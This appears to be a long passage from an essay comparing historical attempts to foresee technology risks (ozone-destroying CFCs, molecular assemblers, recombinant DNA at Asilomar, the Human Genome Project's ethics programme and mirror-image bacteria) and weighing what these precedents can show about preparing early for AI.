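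These changes greatly altered any calculation of the harm. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the Academy's estimate that each 1 per cent of ozone lost would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer. If the effect is proportional, a loss of 16.5 per cent means 198,000 to 495,000 more cases, and a loss of 2 per cent means 24,000 to 60,000. A British government report of the time doubted the significance of such depletion estimates because scientists understood so little about the process.

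The United States began restricting CFCs before estimates of the damage had settled. Federal officials decided in 1975 that CFCs were a legitimate cause for concern and should be restricted unless new evidence removed that concern, and in 1978 the government banned them as propellants in most spray cans. Spray cans were an easy place to start because manufacturers could use cheaper propellants such as butane, or sell pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, so even the low estimates of the damage justified the change. There was no equally cheap substitute for CFCs in refrigerators. *Ozone Layer Depletion* points out that CFCs remained in widespread use for cooling, insulation, cleaning and foams, and by the mid-1980s the world was again producing nearly as much as in 1974.

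CFCs also stay in the air for a long time, which strengthened the case for an early start. CFC-12, one of the two main kinds, has an average lifetime of about 100 years. If everyone had stopped releasing it at once, e^(−50/100), or about 61 per cent, would still have been in the air 50 years later. A country that banned spray cans too early could lift the ban the following year, but the effects of waiting for proof would last for generations.

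### The hole and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, promising to do research and share information about the ozone layer, but they could not agree to limit CFCs. Two months later, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that about 40 per cent of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing every spring.

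No model had predicted anything like this. The Academy's latest report projected a loss of 2 to 4 per cent, spread over many decades, and the models placed most of the damage about 40 kilometres up, more than twice the height of the hole. Farman's team found the hole with an instrument designed in the 1920s, at a station that had been measuring ozone since the 1950s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software that processed its data had marked them as probable errors. In August 1985 NASA showed satellite images that confirmed the hole.

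The models had left out the chemistry of ice. *A Hole in the Sky* explains that reactions on the surface of ice particles hasten the destruction of ozone. In the dark Antarctic winter, the stratosphere gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. On their surfaces, the two compounds that had made the models so reassuring react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms, and the ozone disappears within weeks. Many of the models also treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, averaged over the whole globe, so they could not have shown a hole over the Antarctic. The global average was a reasonable estimate in itself, since CHISE's *Ozone depletion* puts the decline in the world's total ozone since the late 1970s at about 4 per cent.

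In 1986 scientists still had several explanations for the hole. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the reactions on ice, while others thought that winds were bringing up air with little ozone, or that solar activity was responsible. To test these explanations, NASA flew research aircraft into the hole from southern Chile in August and September 1987. Where the instruments measured a lot of chlorine monoxide, the ClO in Molina and Rowland's cycle, there was little ozone.

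NASA announced these results on 30 September, two weeks after 24 countries and the European Community had signed the Montreal Protocol. The negotiators had mostly set the hole aside, because nobody could yet explain it, and argued from older predictions of gradual ozone loss. The hole probably still influenced them, since it was in the newspapers throughout the talks, but they did not claim to know its cause.

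They also wrote the treaty so that it could change with the science. Countries would first freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries had ten more years. Experts would review the evidence at least every four years, and the parties could tighten the limits in response. The first review came in 1989. Its chapter on possible replacements for CFCs drew on a study by more than 50 scientists that 15 CFC manufacturers had paid for, according to the copy published by NOAA, the US atmospheric agency. In 1990 the parties agreed to stop making CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to the end of 1995.

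The treaty worked. Chlorine in the stratosphere has been falling since about 2000. According to a United Nations assessment completed in 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic. In 2009 a NASA team modelled what would have happened if CFC use had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have gone by 2065. The companies' main replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments extended the treaty to cover them.

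Both sides in the argument about timing can use this history. The claim that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone has held up since 1974, but every estimate of the size of the effect was wrong in some important way. A government that had based its policy on the Academy's best estimate would have tightened its rules in 1979 and relaxed them in 1984, just before the hole appeared. The refined models of 1984 were a worse guide to action than the simple argument from 1974, because their estimates were precise but left out the reaction that mattered most.

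The early decisions were also partly lucky. The models left out chemistry that made ozone loss worse, but they could as easily have left out a reaction that protected ozone. The spray-can ban would then look like a false alarm, though one that cost little. The scientists who started work in the 1970s did not foresee the ozone hole, but their work meant that instruments, trained chemists and a draft theory were ready when it appeared, and finding the cause took only about two years.

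### Machines that build with molecules

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler described assemblers, machines that would build almost anything by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. He expected them to bring enormous wealth and far longer lives, and warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten all life on earth. He thought the technology was inevitable, so he urged people to work out its effects in advance.

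The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped molecules of carbon, read the book in 1991 and credited it with starting his work on nanotechnology. Ten years later he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to hold every atom near the reaction site. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them.

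Drexler replied in an open letter, and Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced the exchange that followed. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes, the proteins that drive the chemistry of living cells, build complicated molecules without them. Smalley accepted this, but pointed out that known enzymes work in water, where nobody can make steel or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler's machines did not use water, Smalley argued, they would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

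Drexler answered that the machines would contain no enzymes and would be more like factories. Conveyors would bring molecules together in the right position, and keeping them apart until then would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, because the right one requires all their atoms to move in a particular way. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

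Smalley's objection about fingers was poor, because it ruled out only a design that Drexler had not proposed. His objection that only a short list of reactions would work was much better. Drexler had calculations to show that some reactions would be reliable, but no machine that carried them out, and Smalley had no proof that the list was short. Smalley also took Drexler's failure to supply a working method as a sign that he privately agreed, which does not follow. Both men were confident about something that only experiments could settle. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council, which Congress had asked to study the matter, reported that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would be able to do, and recommended experiments.

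The dispute was also about public fear and funding. Smalley worried that talk of dangerous machines would turn the public against nanotechnology. He had recently read 30 essays by Texas schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler thought that false assurances would cause a worse backlash later. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that politicians in Washington believed they were paying for Drexler's molecular manufacturing, while the industry mostly had modest aims such as stain-resistant trousers.

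Congress did pay for some study of the social effects. Two days after the debate appeared in print, President George W. Bush signed a law that made research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns part of the federal nanotechnology programme. In 2005 the National Science Foundation gave two university centres about $11 million over five years to study nanotechnology in society. That was about 0.2 per cent of the whole programme's spending, which was then about $1.2 billion a year.

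Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has yet built a general-purpose molecular assembler. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected molecular assembly to be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. Chemists have made some much simpler devices. In 2013 a team at the University of Manchester built a molecule that picks up three amino acids in order and joins them, but it took hours to make each bond, and it worked in a liquid. The long wait for an assembler counts against Drexler's sense of urgency, but it does not show that Smalley was right, since four decades also passed between the first talk of atomic energy and the bomb.

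The analysis cost little money. It did more harm by using up attention and trust, a complaint Alfred Nordmann made about speculation in general. Much of the public argument in the early 2000s was about "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines that eats the living world, while companies were already selling products containing tiny particles whose effects on the lungs few people had studied. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that self-copying machines were on the way, and asked regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh found that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused the same kind of inflammation as asbestos. Toxicologists could look for that danger without a theory of assemblers, because they already knew what long, thin fibres do to the body.

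The work had some benefits too. It drew people into the field, including Smalley, and helped persuade politicians to fund it, although little of the money went to what Drexler had in mind. It also changed Drexler's account of the danger. By 2003 his designs were desktop factories with no free-roaming robots, and the next year he and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody would need to build a self-copying machine that could survive outside a factory. If they were right, grey goo could only be made on purpose. Their argument may prove useful if anyone builds a desktop factory.

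## Three cases from biology

Bacteria copy themselves, as would the machines Eric Drexler described, which nobody has built. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put genes from one species into another, and they had to decide whether to continue before anyone knew what the altered bacteria would do.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from bacteria, making what biologists call recombinant DNA. The laboratory planned to put this DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, another biologist, heard about the plan and feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer among people. Berg was annoyed, but after talking to colleagues he put the experiment on hold.

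A year later Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier method for joining DNA from any two organisms. His audience was excited but worried, and voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy set up a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 asked scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments, such as giving bacteria genes from tumour viruses. As Grace recounts in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), everyone complied, although nobody enforced the pause and some scientists thought it unnecessary.

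In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. They admitted that they could not estimate the risks well, and gave "this ignorance" as the reason for caution in their summary statement, which Peterson (2010) reprints in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers, but that a few experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory. They also agreed that precautions should be strictest at first and change as scientists learned more.

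The conference sorted experiments into four classes of estimated risk, minimal, low, moderate and high (Making Science Public, *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, 2026), and assigned stricter containment to the riskier ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines combined physical barriers, from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory, with bacteria weakened so that they could hardly live outside the laboratory. At the middle grade of weakening, no more than one cell in 100 million was supposed to preserve the new DNA outside the laboratory.

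The effects of the two kinds of barrier multiply. If a laboratory lets out a thousandth as many bacteria as an open bench, and only one in 100 million of those survives, the barriers together cut the number of survivors by a factor of 100 billion, as long as they do not fail for the same reason. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed.

It was harder to estimate how much harm the survivors might do, because nobody had any data. The guidelines instead judged the risk by how closely the source animal was related to humans, since a virus hidden in a monkey's DNA is more likely to infect people than one hidden in a frog's. Scientists who wanted to put random pieces of monkey DNA into bacteria needed either the most secure laboratory or the most weakened bacteria. With frog DNA, they could use a much more ordinary laboratory and bacteria weakened to the middle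 grade.

These rules let most research continue, but they made some of it harder. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria had to travel to Porton Down, Britain's biological defence centre, to find a laboratory secure enough to work with human genes.

By then there was evidence that the rules were too strict. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in gut infections concluded that nobody was likely to turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ by accident. That year biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot cut out, so the genes seldom work in bacteria. NIH scientists then tested the original fear directly by feeding mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice did not become infected. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1979 and several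 times afterwards, and by 2015 they placed few limits on the research.

The historian Susan Wright, whom Peterson quotes, objected that the NIH dismantled the controls after about five years without adequate knowledge of the hazards. The evidence was good for one laboratory strain and much thinner for other organisms, and by 1979 companies were eager to use the technique. Decades of safe use have supported the decision, but the NIH could not have known they would.

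### Whether Asilomar worked

To judge how closely the case resembles efforts to prepare for AI, Grace asked whether the risks of recombinant DNA research were real and whether the precautions helped. Scientists now widely agree that the research is fairly safe and that an accident is very unlikely to create a dangerous organism.

It is less clear whether the scientists of 1975 should have known this. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued from natural selection that altered bacteria would compete poorly with wild ones and would not threaten the public. He was right that the public was safe, but scientists did not yet know that DNA often moves between species in nature, which makes artificial combinations less strange than they seemed. Grace found no strong evidence that a disaster had been close, and no strong argument for safety that everyone should have accepted at the time. The people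 who asked for caution did not necessarily think harm was likely, so its absence does not prove them wrong.

The effort achieved its organisers' immediate aims. Scientists observed the pause, the conference reached an agreement, and even companies followed the guidelines, though they did not have to. Laboratory safety also improved, having been poor because the field was growing fast and attracting scientists who had never learned to handle microbes. Berg told Grace that openness about the dangers had won scientists a good deal of public trust. David Baltimore, another organiser, thought worry about engineered germs had probably drawn attention away from natural ones, which still make better weapons.

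Nobody knows whether the precautions prevented a real disaster. Grace gives the example of a laboratory from which an organism escapes about once a month. Better procedures might halve the chance of an escape. That would prevent half the illness if the organism causes only stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, it would only delay the end by about a month. Imperfect containment can limit repeated small harms, but containment has to be almost perfect to prevent a permanent catastrophe.

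The people at Asilomar acted before there was a theory of the risk but after the technology had arrived, so the conference was also not an early analysis in the usual sense. Baltimore did not know of anyone who had predicted the efficient new methods, and he recalled that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy considering the experiments that laboratories could already do.

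### What the scientists left out

The organisers of the Asilomar meeting excluded genetic engineering of human beings and biological weapons. The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained the same year that nobody there had explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications, according to Inf'OGM (2025), a French site critical of genetic engineering. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the meeting had concentrated "on the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025).

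Leaving out weapons was a mistake, at least in hindsight. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that people thought the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, had largely dealt with the problem. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, was secretly building up a large weapons programme that used the new genetics.

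Critics also objected that the people making the decision wanted to do the experiments themselves. The historian Sheldon Krimsky pointed out that they mainly assessed the experiments that interested them, not what companies or others might do with the technique. Few specialists in public health or the environment took part. Berg, James Watson and the biochemist Maxine Singer noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Pollack, who had raised the alarm, admitted that he would probably have explained his worries away if his own work had been at stake.

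The organisers did not expect agreement and planned to issue their recommendations without a vote, but the participants insisted on voting and overwhelmingly supported them. The night before, a law professor had frightened many of the participants by explaining who might have to pay if recombinant DNA hurt anyone. They also feared that the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. These fears made strict rules easier to accept, but they would not have helped if the right answer had been to stop the research altogether.

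Baltimore and Berg defended the narrow agenda. They told Grace that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, on which evidence could change people's minds. In 2001 Berg wrote that a similar meeting about ethical, religious and economic conflicts would end in "acrimony and policy stagnation". This is a good reason not to settle everything at one short meeting, and a wider agenda might well have prevented any agreement on containment. But it does not justify scientists settling even the containment rules with so little outside advice.

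The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took a different approach. In 1976 it halted some experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a review board made up mostly of nonscientists. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. Its members had started with no knowledge of molecular biology, and they reached much the same conclusion as the NIH.

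In February 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar for the 50th anniversary. They included social scientists, artists, officials and people from industry, and this time weapons were on the agenda. Over the next three months the participants wrote 27 "entreaties", or urgent requests, rather than one joint conclusion. Each entreaty needed the support of at least a tenth of the participants. One condemns biological weapons. Another proposes graded access to the data used in AI models for biology, by analogy with the graded laboratories of 1976.

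Some of the discussion was about where the 1975 approach no longer works. John Marken, who helped run one of the themes, writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the first conference treated containment and safety as much the same thing. This makes little sense for bacteria that farmers deliberately spread on fields. Software is also hard to contain. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out the sequences of viruses that infect people, but within a month of its publication a user had put such data back and posted the new version online.

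Making Science Public compares the 2025 meeting unfavourably with the one in 1975. The scientists in 1975 made a promise about their own work, which the NIH could turn into a rule, while the 2025 meeting issued entreaties, which ask other people to act and bind nobody. Critics outside the meeting went further in an open statement, reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), which challenged the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose. The criticism in Making Science Public is mostly fair, but the 1975 promise was easier to make because it covered one technique in a small field with one main funder. The 2025 meeting covered weapons, farming and AI, which had no such funder in common.

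### The human genome and its ethics programme

James Watson signed the call for a pause in 1974, but soon changed his mind and voted against the Asilomar statement. In 1988 he took charge of the NIH's part of the Human Genome Project, the plan to read all three billion letters of human DNA, and announced that some of its money would go to studying the consequences. The programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) began in 1990, at the same time as the science.

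The NIH at first gave the programme about 3 per cent of its genome budget. From 1993 Congress required it to give at least 5 per cent, while the Department of Energy, the other American partner, spent about 3 per cent. The United States spent roughly $2.7 billion on the whole project, and 3 to 5 per cent of that is $81 million to $135 million. No government had previously funded so much ethical research alongside a scientific project. This is the clearest case of the parallel view in practice, because the same budget funded both the science and the study of its effects.

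The programme did not have to wait for a theory of how genes cause disease. In the early 1970s several American states had required tests for the sickle-cell trait, which is most common among Black Americans. Carriers have one copy of the gene and are usually healthy, but some lost jobs or paid more for insurance, and the Air Force Academy turned carriers away until 1981. Members of families with Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, had been able to take a predictive test since the mid-1980s, although there was no treatment. People could infer from these cases that new tests would arrive long before new cures, and that employers and insurers would be interested in the results.

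Some of the work led directly to medical advice. Scientists found the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, which made it possible to test whether healthy people might have a child with the disease. The programme paid for trials of this testing from 1991. Few people in the general public wanted the test, but pregnant women were more interested. In 1997 an NIH panel used these results to recommend offering the test to couples expecting or planning a child, rather than to everyone.

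The programme also changed how the project worked. By 1996 it was clear that some of the DNA scientists planned to sequence came from people whose identities laboratory staff knew and who had not properly consented to its publication. The project's leaders issued new rules on consent and anonymity, and laboratories collected fresh samples. The rules did not fully work. The magazine *Undark* reported in 2024 that about 70 per cent of the published sequence came from one man, although the consent form had led donors to expect no more than a tenth from any one person.

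The best-known result is a law against genetic discrimination. In 1995 the programme's working group and a breast cancer group recommended that health insurers should not use genetic information to deny people coverage or charge them more. Congress included part of this recommendation in a health insurance law the next year. Louise Slaughter, a member of the House of Representatives, had introduced a broader bill in 1995, and after repeated attempts it became the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. The Act bars health insurers and most employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information, but does not cover life insurance.

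The programme contributed to the Act indirectly. Researchers it had funded supplied arguments and evidence, and the project's leaders pressed Congress to act. Patients' groups also pressed Congress, and might have succeeded without the research. Most of the evidence was about fear of discrimination. Few people could show that an insurer had discriminated against them because of a genetic test, but when NIH researchers offered women a test for breast cancer risk, about a third declined it and gave insurance as the reason. A law could reduce that fear even if discrimination was rare.

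The most serious criticism was that the programme had no route into policy. It mainly gave grants to academics, who wrote papers and had no duty to advise anyone. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives concluded that the government needed an independent body to turn such work into policy. The working group had no authority over other agencies and depended on funding from the genome office, whose work it was supposed to examine. The lawyer Lori Andrews resigned as its head in 1996, and it was dissolved the following year. Andrews later wrote that Watson had admitted wanting a group that would talk endlessly and get nothing done.

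Even when the programme's advice reached government, it could have little effect. In 1997, one of its task forces recommended closer oversight of genetic tests. This led to a federal advisory committee, which proposed in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration review new tests before laboratories sold them. The agency did not issue a general rule for laboratories' own tests until 2024, and a federal court struck it down in March 2025. More theory would not have helped, because the analysts had already identified the problem in good time.

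The science did correct some early expectations. When the project began, many biologists thought that people had as many as 100,000 genes, and much of the ethical debate rested on the assumption that tests would reveal a person's medical future as clearly as the test for Huntington's does. People turned out to have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and most common diseases depend on many genetic differences, each with a small effect. A typical test result is therefore much less useful to an insurer than people feared. The case for privacy and consent still held, because it depended on what people might do with genetic information and not on the number of genes.

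### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. In a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, all these molecules would be reversed. By itself, it would function just like an ordinary bacterium. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

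According to *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026), scientists first warned in 1992 against creating mirror organisms. Despite the warning, public funders in Europe, the United States and China later paid for projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019. For about 30 years, people knew there might be a danger, but nobody analysed it thoroughly.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), and a technical report of about 300 pages. They judged that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would need large investments. Some had hoped to create such bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. They concluded that nobody should make mirror life unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe.

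The argument starts from the principle that biological molecules recognise one another by shape. An immune system detects bacteria partly through molecules that fit parts of the invader, as a right hand fits a right-handed glove. The parts of a mirror bacterium would have the wrong shape for many of these molecules. Experiments with single mirror proteins support this. Immune cells have trouble cutting such proteins into the pieces they use to alert other immune cells, and the proteins do not reliably cause the body to make antibodies. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small injuries, and the immune system normally kills them. If it failed, even a harmless kind of bacterium might multiply until it killed its host.

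The same principle applies outside the body. Viruses that kill bacteria have to use their victims' molecules, so natural ones could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. Ecologists have often seen an introduced species spread because nothing in its new home eats it. But much of the food that ordinary bacteria live on has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium to use.

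Whether it would spread depends on which of these effects is larger. Suppose that ordinary bacteria in some soil divide at a rate g and die at the same rate, so that their numbers stay constant. If mirror bacteria divide at a fraction f of that rate and die at a fraction p of it, their population grows at the rate

r = g(f − p)

With g at 0.7 a day, the bacteria would double daily if none died. With f at 0.3 and p at 0.2, the mirror bacteria would grow much more slowly than ordinary ones normally do, but their number would still double about every ten days. If p were 0.4 instead, their number would halve every ten days and they would die out. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, which would vary from place to place.

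The argument has other gaps. Scientists have tested the immune system's response to mirror molecules but not to a whole mirror organism. They know less about the immune systems of plants and insects than about those of people and mice. Adamala and colleagues therefore wrote that they could not rule out deadly infections across many species, but they did not say they expected them. They added that a mirror bacterium able to live in only a few places could still do permanent harm.

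The most direct experiment would be to make a mirror bacterium and observe it, but that would create the danger. With recombinant DNA, the NIH could feed altered bacteria to mice in a sealed building and relax the rules afterwards. Adamala and colleagues thought even a secure laboratory would not be enough for mirror bacteria, because accidents happen, other people could copy the method, and someone could remove any safeguards built into the organism. They recommended more research on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which can reduce the uncertainty without creating anything that reproduces.

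The case for restraint is also stronger because the benefits of mirror bacteria are small. Mirror molecules are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria. Society would therefore lose little from a ban, as with the American ban on CFCs in spray cans. Permanently stopping recombinant DNA research, by contrast, would have meant giving up insulin and many other medicines.

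### Who disagrees, and what governments have done

Hardly any scientists want to make a mirror organism. They mostly disagree about how worried to be now and which related research to restrict. In 2025 the biochemist Ting Zhu, whose group in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* that fear of a still-remote organism should not stop work on mirror molecules. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas compared early restrictions to banning the transistor because of cybercrime decades later. The comparison works better against a ban on mirror chemistry in general than against a ban on the organism itself, since people wanted transistors for many purposes besides cybercrime.

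Adamala and colleagues proposed no new limits on most research into mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells, but wanted to prevent a few steps that come close to a complete mirror organism. Those steps are hard to identify exactly, because the same laboratory advance may help both a drug company and someone trying to make a mirror cell.

Other critics have asked who funds the warnings. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate at the World Health Organization, points out that mainstream public agencies paid for the early science, whereas much of the money for the warnings has come from philanthropies concerned with existential risk. This is a reason to have other people check the analysis, but not much of a reason to reject it, because several of the scientists who gave the warning had been working towards the technology and had something to lose. At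 the same debate, Gérard Escher, an adviser to the organisers, argued for a few narrow red lines rather than a broad framework that tries to anticipate every danger.

Scientists acted before governments did. After the meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two scientists who worked on the *Science* paper wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped, but that self-restraint would not be enough because it does not bind anyone who wants to do harm. A conference in Paris followed in June 2025, and the US National Academies began their own study.

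The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, has since called for a global forum to agree on red lines well before the technology is feasible. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The restriction appears in a footnote to a much broader policy on dangerous biological research, which acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would need further legislation. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, no government had yet banned mirror life research by law, and scientists disagreed on whether a ban made sense at this stage.

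The broader policy has been controversial for reasons that have little to do with mirror life. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American microbiologists' society, which objects that the policy's loosely defined categories will obstruct work on infectious diseases. A funding ban on mirror organisms alone would have affected hardly anyone, but the government included it in a list that also covers research people are doing now, so the ban has become part of that dispute.

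Estimates of how soon scientists could create mirror life have not changed much. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published in November by the research organisation RAND, Glickstein (2026) suggests that they might be able to do so in 10 to 30 years.

### When each analysis began and what it used

| Case | When serious analysis began | State of the technology | Main knowledge used |
|---|---|---|---|
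| Recombinant DNA | 1973 to 1975 | Already in use | Experience with dangerous microbes, and guesses based on kinship between species |
| Human genome | 1988 to 1990 | About ten years before a draft of the genome | Experience with earlier genetic tests, employers and insurers |
| Mirror bacteria | 2024, after brief warnings from 1992 | Probably ten to 30 years away | General principles of immunity and ecology, and tests on mirror molecules |

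The analysts who started latest did not know the most about the risk. The scientists at Asilomar could already make recombinant bacteria, but they had little idea how dangerous the bacteria were. The specialists who met at Falmouth in 1977 relied largely on what they already knew about how *E. coli* causes disease, and could have said much of it at Asilomar two years earlier if the organisers had invited them. The group that studied mirror bacteria included immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists from the beginning, so it is less likely to have missed an objection from another field.

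General principles helped in both cases, although they led to opposite conclusions. Davis used natural selection to argue that recombinant bacteria would be feeble, and experience proved him right. A similar argument suggests that mirror bacteria would be poor at finding food, but they would also escape most of the viruses and predators that limit other bacteria. Davis could ignore that possibility because recombinant *E. coli* faces the same viruses and predators as any other *E. coli*.

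The genome programme needed a different kind of knowledge, because its main questions were about institutions. Biologists could not tell from DNA how an insurer would treat a healthy person with a risky gene, but historians and lawyers already had examples. Those examples helped predict what insurers would want, but were less helpful for predicting how much a test could tell them. People learned that only as the science advanced.

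## How much the historical cases can prove

Some of these case studies began as a response to an objection. Luke Muehlhauser asked a researcher to develop the strongest case against preparing early for AI, and *Can we know what to do about AI?* quotes his summary of it: if AI may be decades away, "how on earth can we know what to do about it now"? The objection would be much weaker if many past early efforts had succeeded.

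An argument from precedent needs a fair sample of past cases that resemble the present in the respects that matter, and some idea of what would have happened if people had acted differently. But a single good case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Molina and Rowland were right about CFCs while much of the chemistry was still unknown, so impact analysis is not always worthless before the theory is complete.

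It is much harder to show that early analysis usually works. Even if four cases were a random sample of all early analyses and three of them were successes, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 19 to 99 per cent.

### Which warnings people remember

The best-known cases are not a random sample. In 1969 the American scientist Frank Donahoe warned in *Nature* about polywater, a new form of water that Soviet chemists believed they had found. He feared that it might turn the oceans into polywater, and called it the most dangerous material on earth. Within a few years, chemists had established that polywater was ordinary water with impurities. Like Szilárd, Donahoe was working out consequences before there was a theory, but histories of foresight rarely include polywater.

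Forgetting false alarms can make early warnings look much more reliable than they were. Suppose people make 100 early warnings and ten come true. If historians remember nine of those ten but only nine of the 90 false alarms, half of the warnings they remember will be correct, although only one in ten of all the warnings came true.

Harms that nobody foresaw are also missing, because there is no early analysis of them to study. Whether CFCs count as a success or a failure of foresight depends on where the history starts. Chemists developed them as refrigerants around 1930, and more than 40 years passed before Molina and Rowland worked out, in 1974, what they would do to ozone. A history that starts in 1974 would record the successful warning but leave out the decades when nobody foresaw the harm.

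Grace found a similar problem within the Asilomar case. Most of the scientists' main actions achieved their immediate aims, but this is unsurprising because Grace chose to study those actions in hindsight for their importance.

For the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke searched more systematically for cases in which scientists or companies restrained a technology with little help from government. Loke collected 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and concluded that such efforts are rare. Only six seemed similar enough to AI development and were documented well enough to study. The two most successful were the physicists' secrecy campaign of 1939 and 1940 and the Asilomar conference, both already well known.

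This does not mean that such efforts usually fail. Loke thinks they are rare mostly because few technologies are so powerful, and governments developed many of those themselves. AI Impacts raises the same question about early efforts in general, since few successes could mean either that many efforts failed or that hardly anyone tried. Two successes would be a respectable record in six attempts but a very poor one in 200.

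Loke also identified five conditions that seem to make self-restraint more likely: an obvious risk, a threat of government regulation, a small field, support from gatekeepers such as journals, and support from eminent scientists. All five are plausible, but six cases are too few to show which matter, since five conditions can be present or absent in 32 combinations. The threat of regulation cannot be essential, because it seems to have played no part in Szilárd's campaign.

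### What would have happened otherwise

NASA's model of a world without limits on CFCs shows what the Montreal Protocol prevented, but not what the early research of the 1970s contributed. The British station in the Antarctic had been measuring ozone since the 1950s and would probably have found the ozone hole even without that research. But chemists would then have had to find the cause from scratch, and the treaty might have come some years later. The value of the early research depends on how long that delay would have been, and any estimate of that is a guess.

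The physicists' secrecy campaign is harder to judge. MIRI blames Joliot-Curie's paper for starting several countries' weapons programmes, but if those programmes would soon have started anyway, Szilárd's failure to prevent its publication made little difference.

The danger feared at Asilomar turned out not to exist, so the precautions had no disaster to prevent. Grace therefore asked what the scientists would have done if the experiments had looked more dangerous. They could have moved many experiments into a stricter class, but they had no extra precautions for those already in the strictest one. Stopping most of the field would have been even harder, because many participants wanted to continue their work and avoid outside regulation, and a significant minority believed that nobody should ever restrict science.

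The conference may have prevented government regulation, but MIRI notes that this benefited society only if such research is better left unregulated, which the study did not try to settle. The conference's role is also uncertain. Paul Berg thought people lost interest in a ban because they began to expect commercial products.

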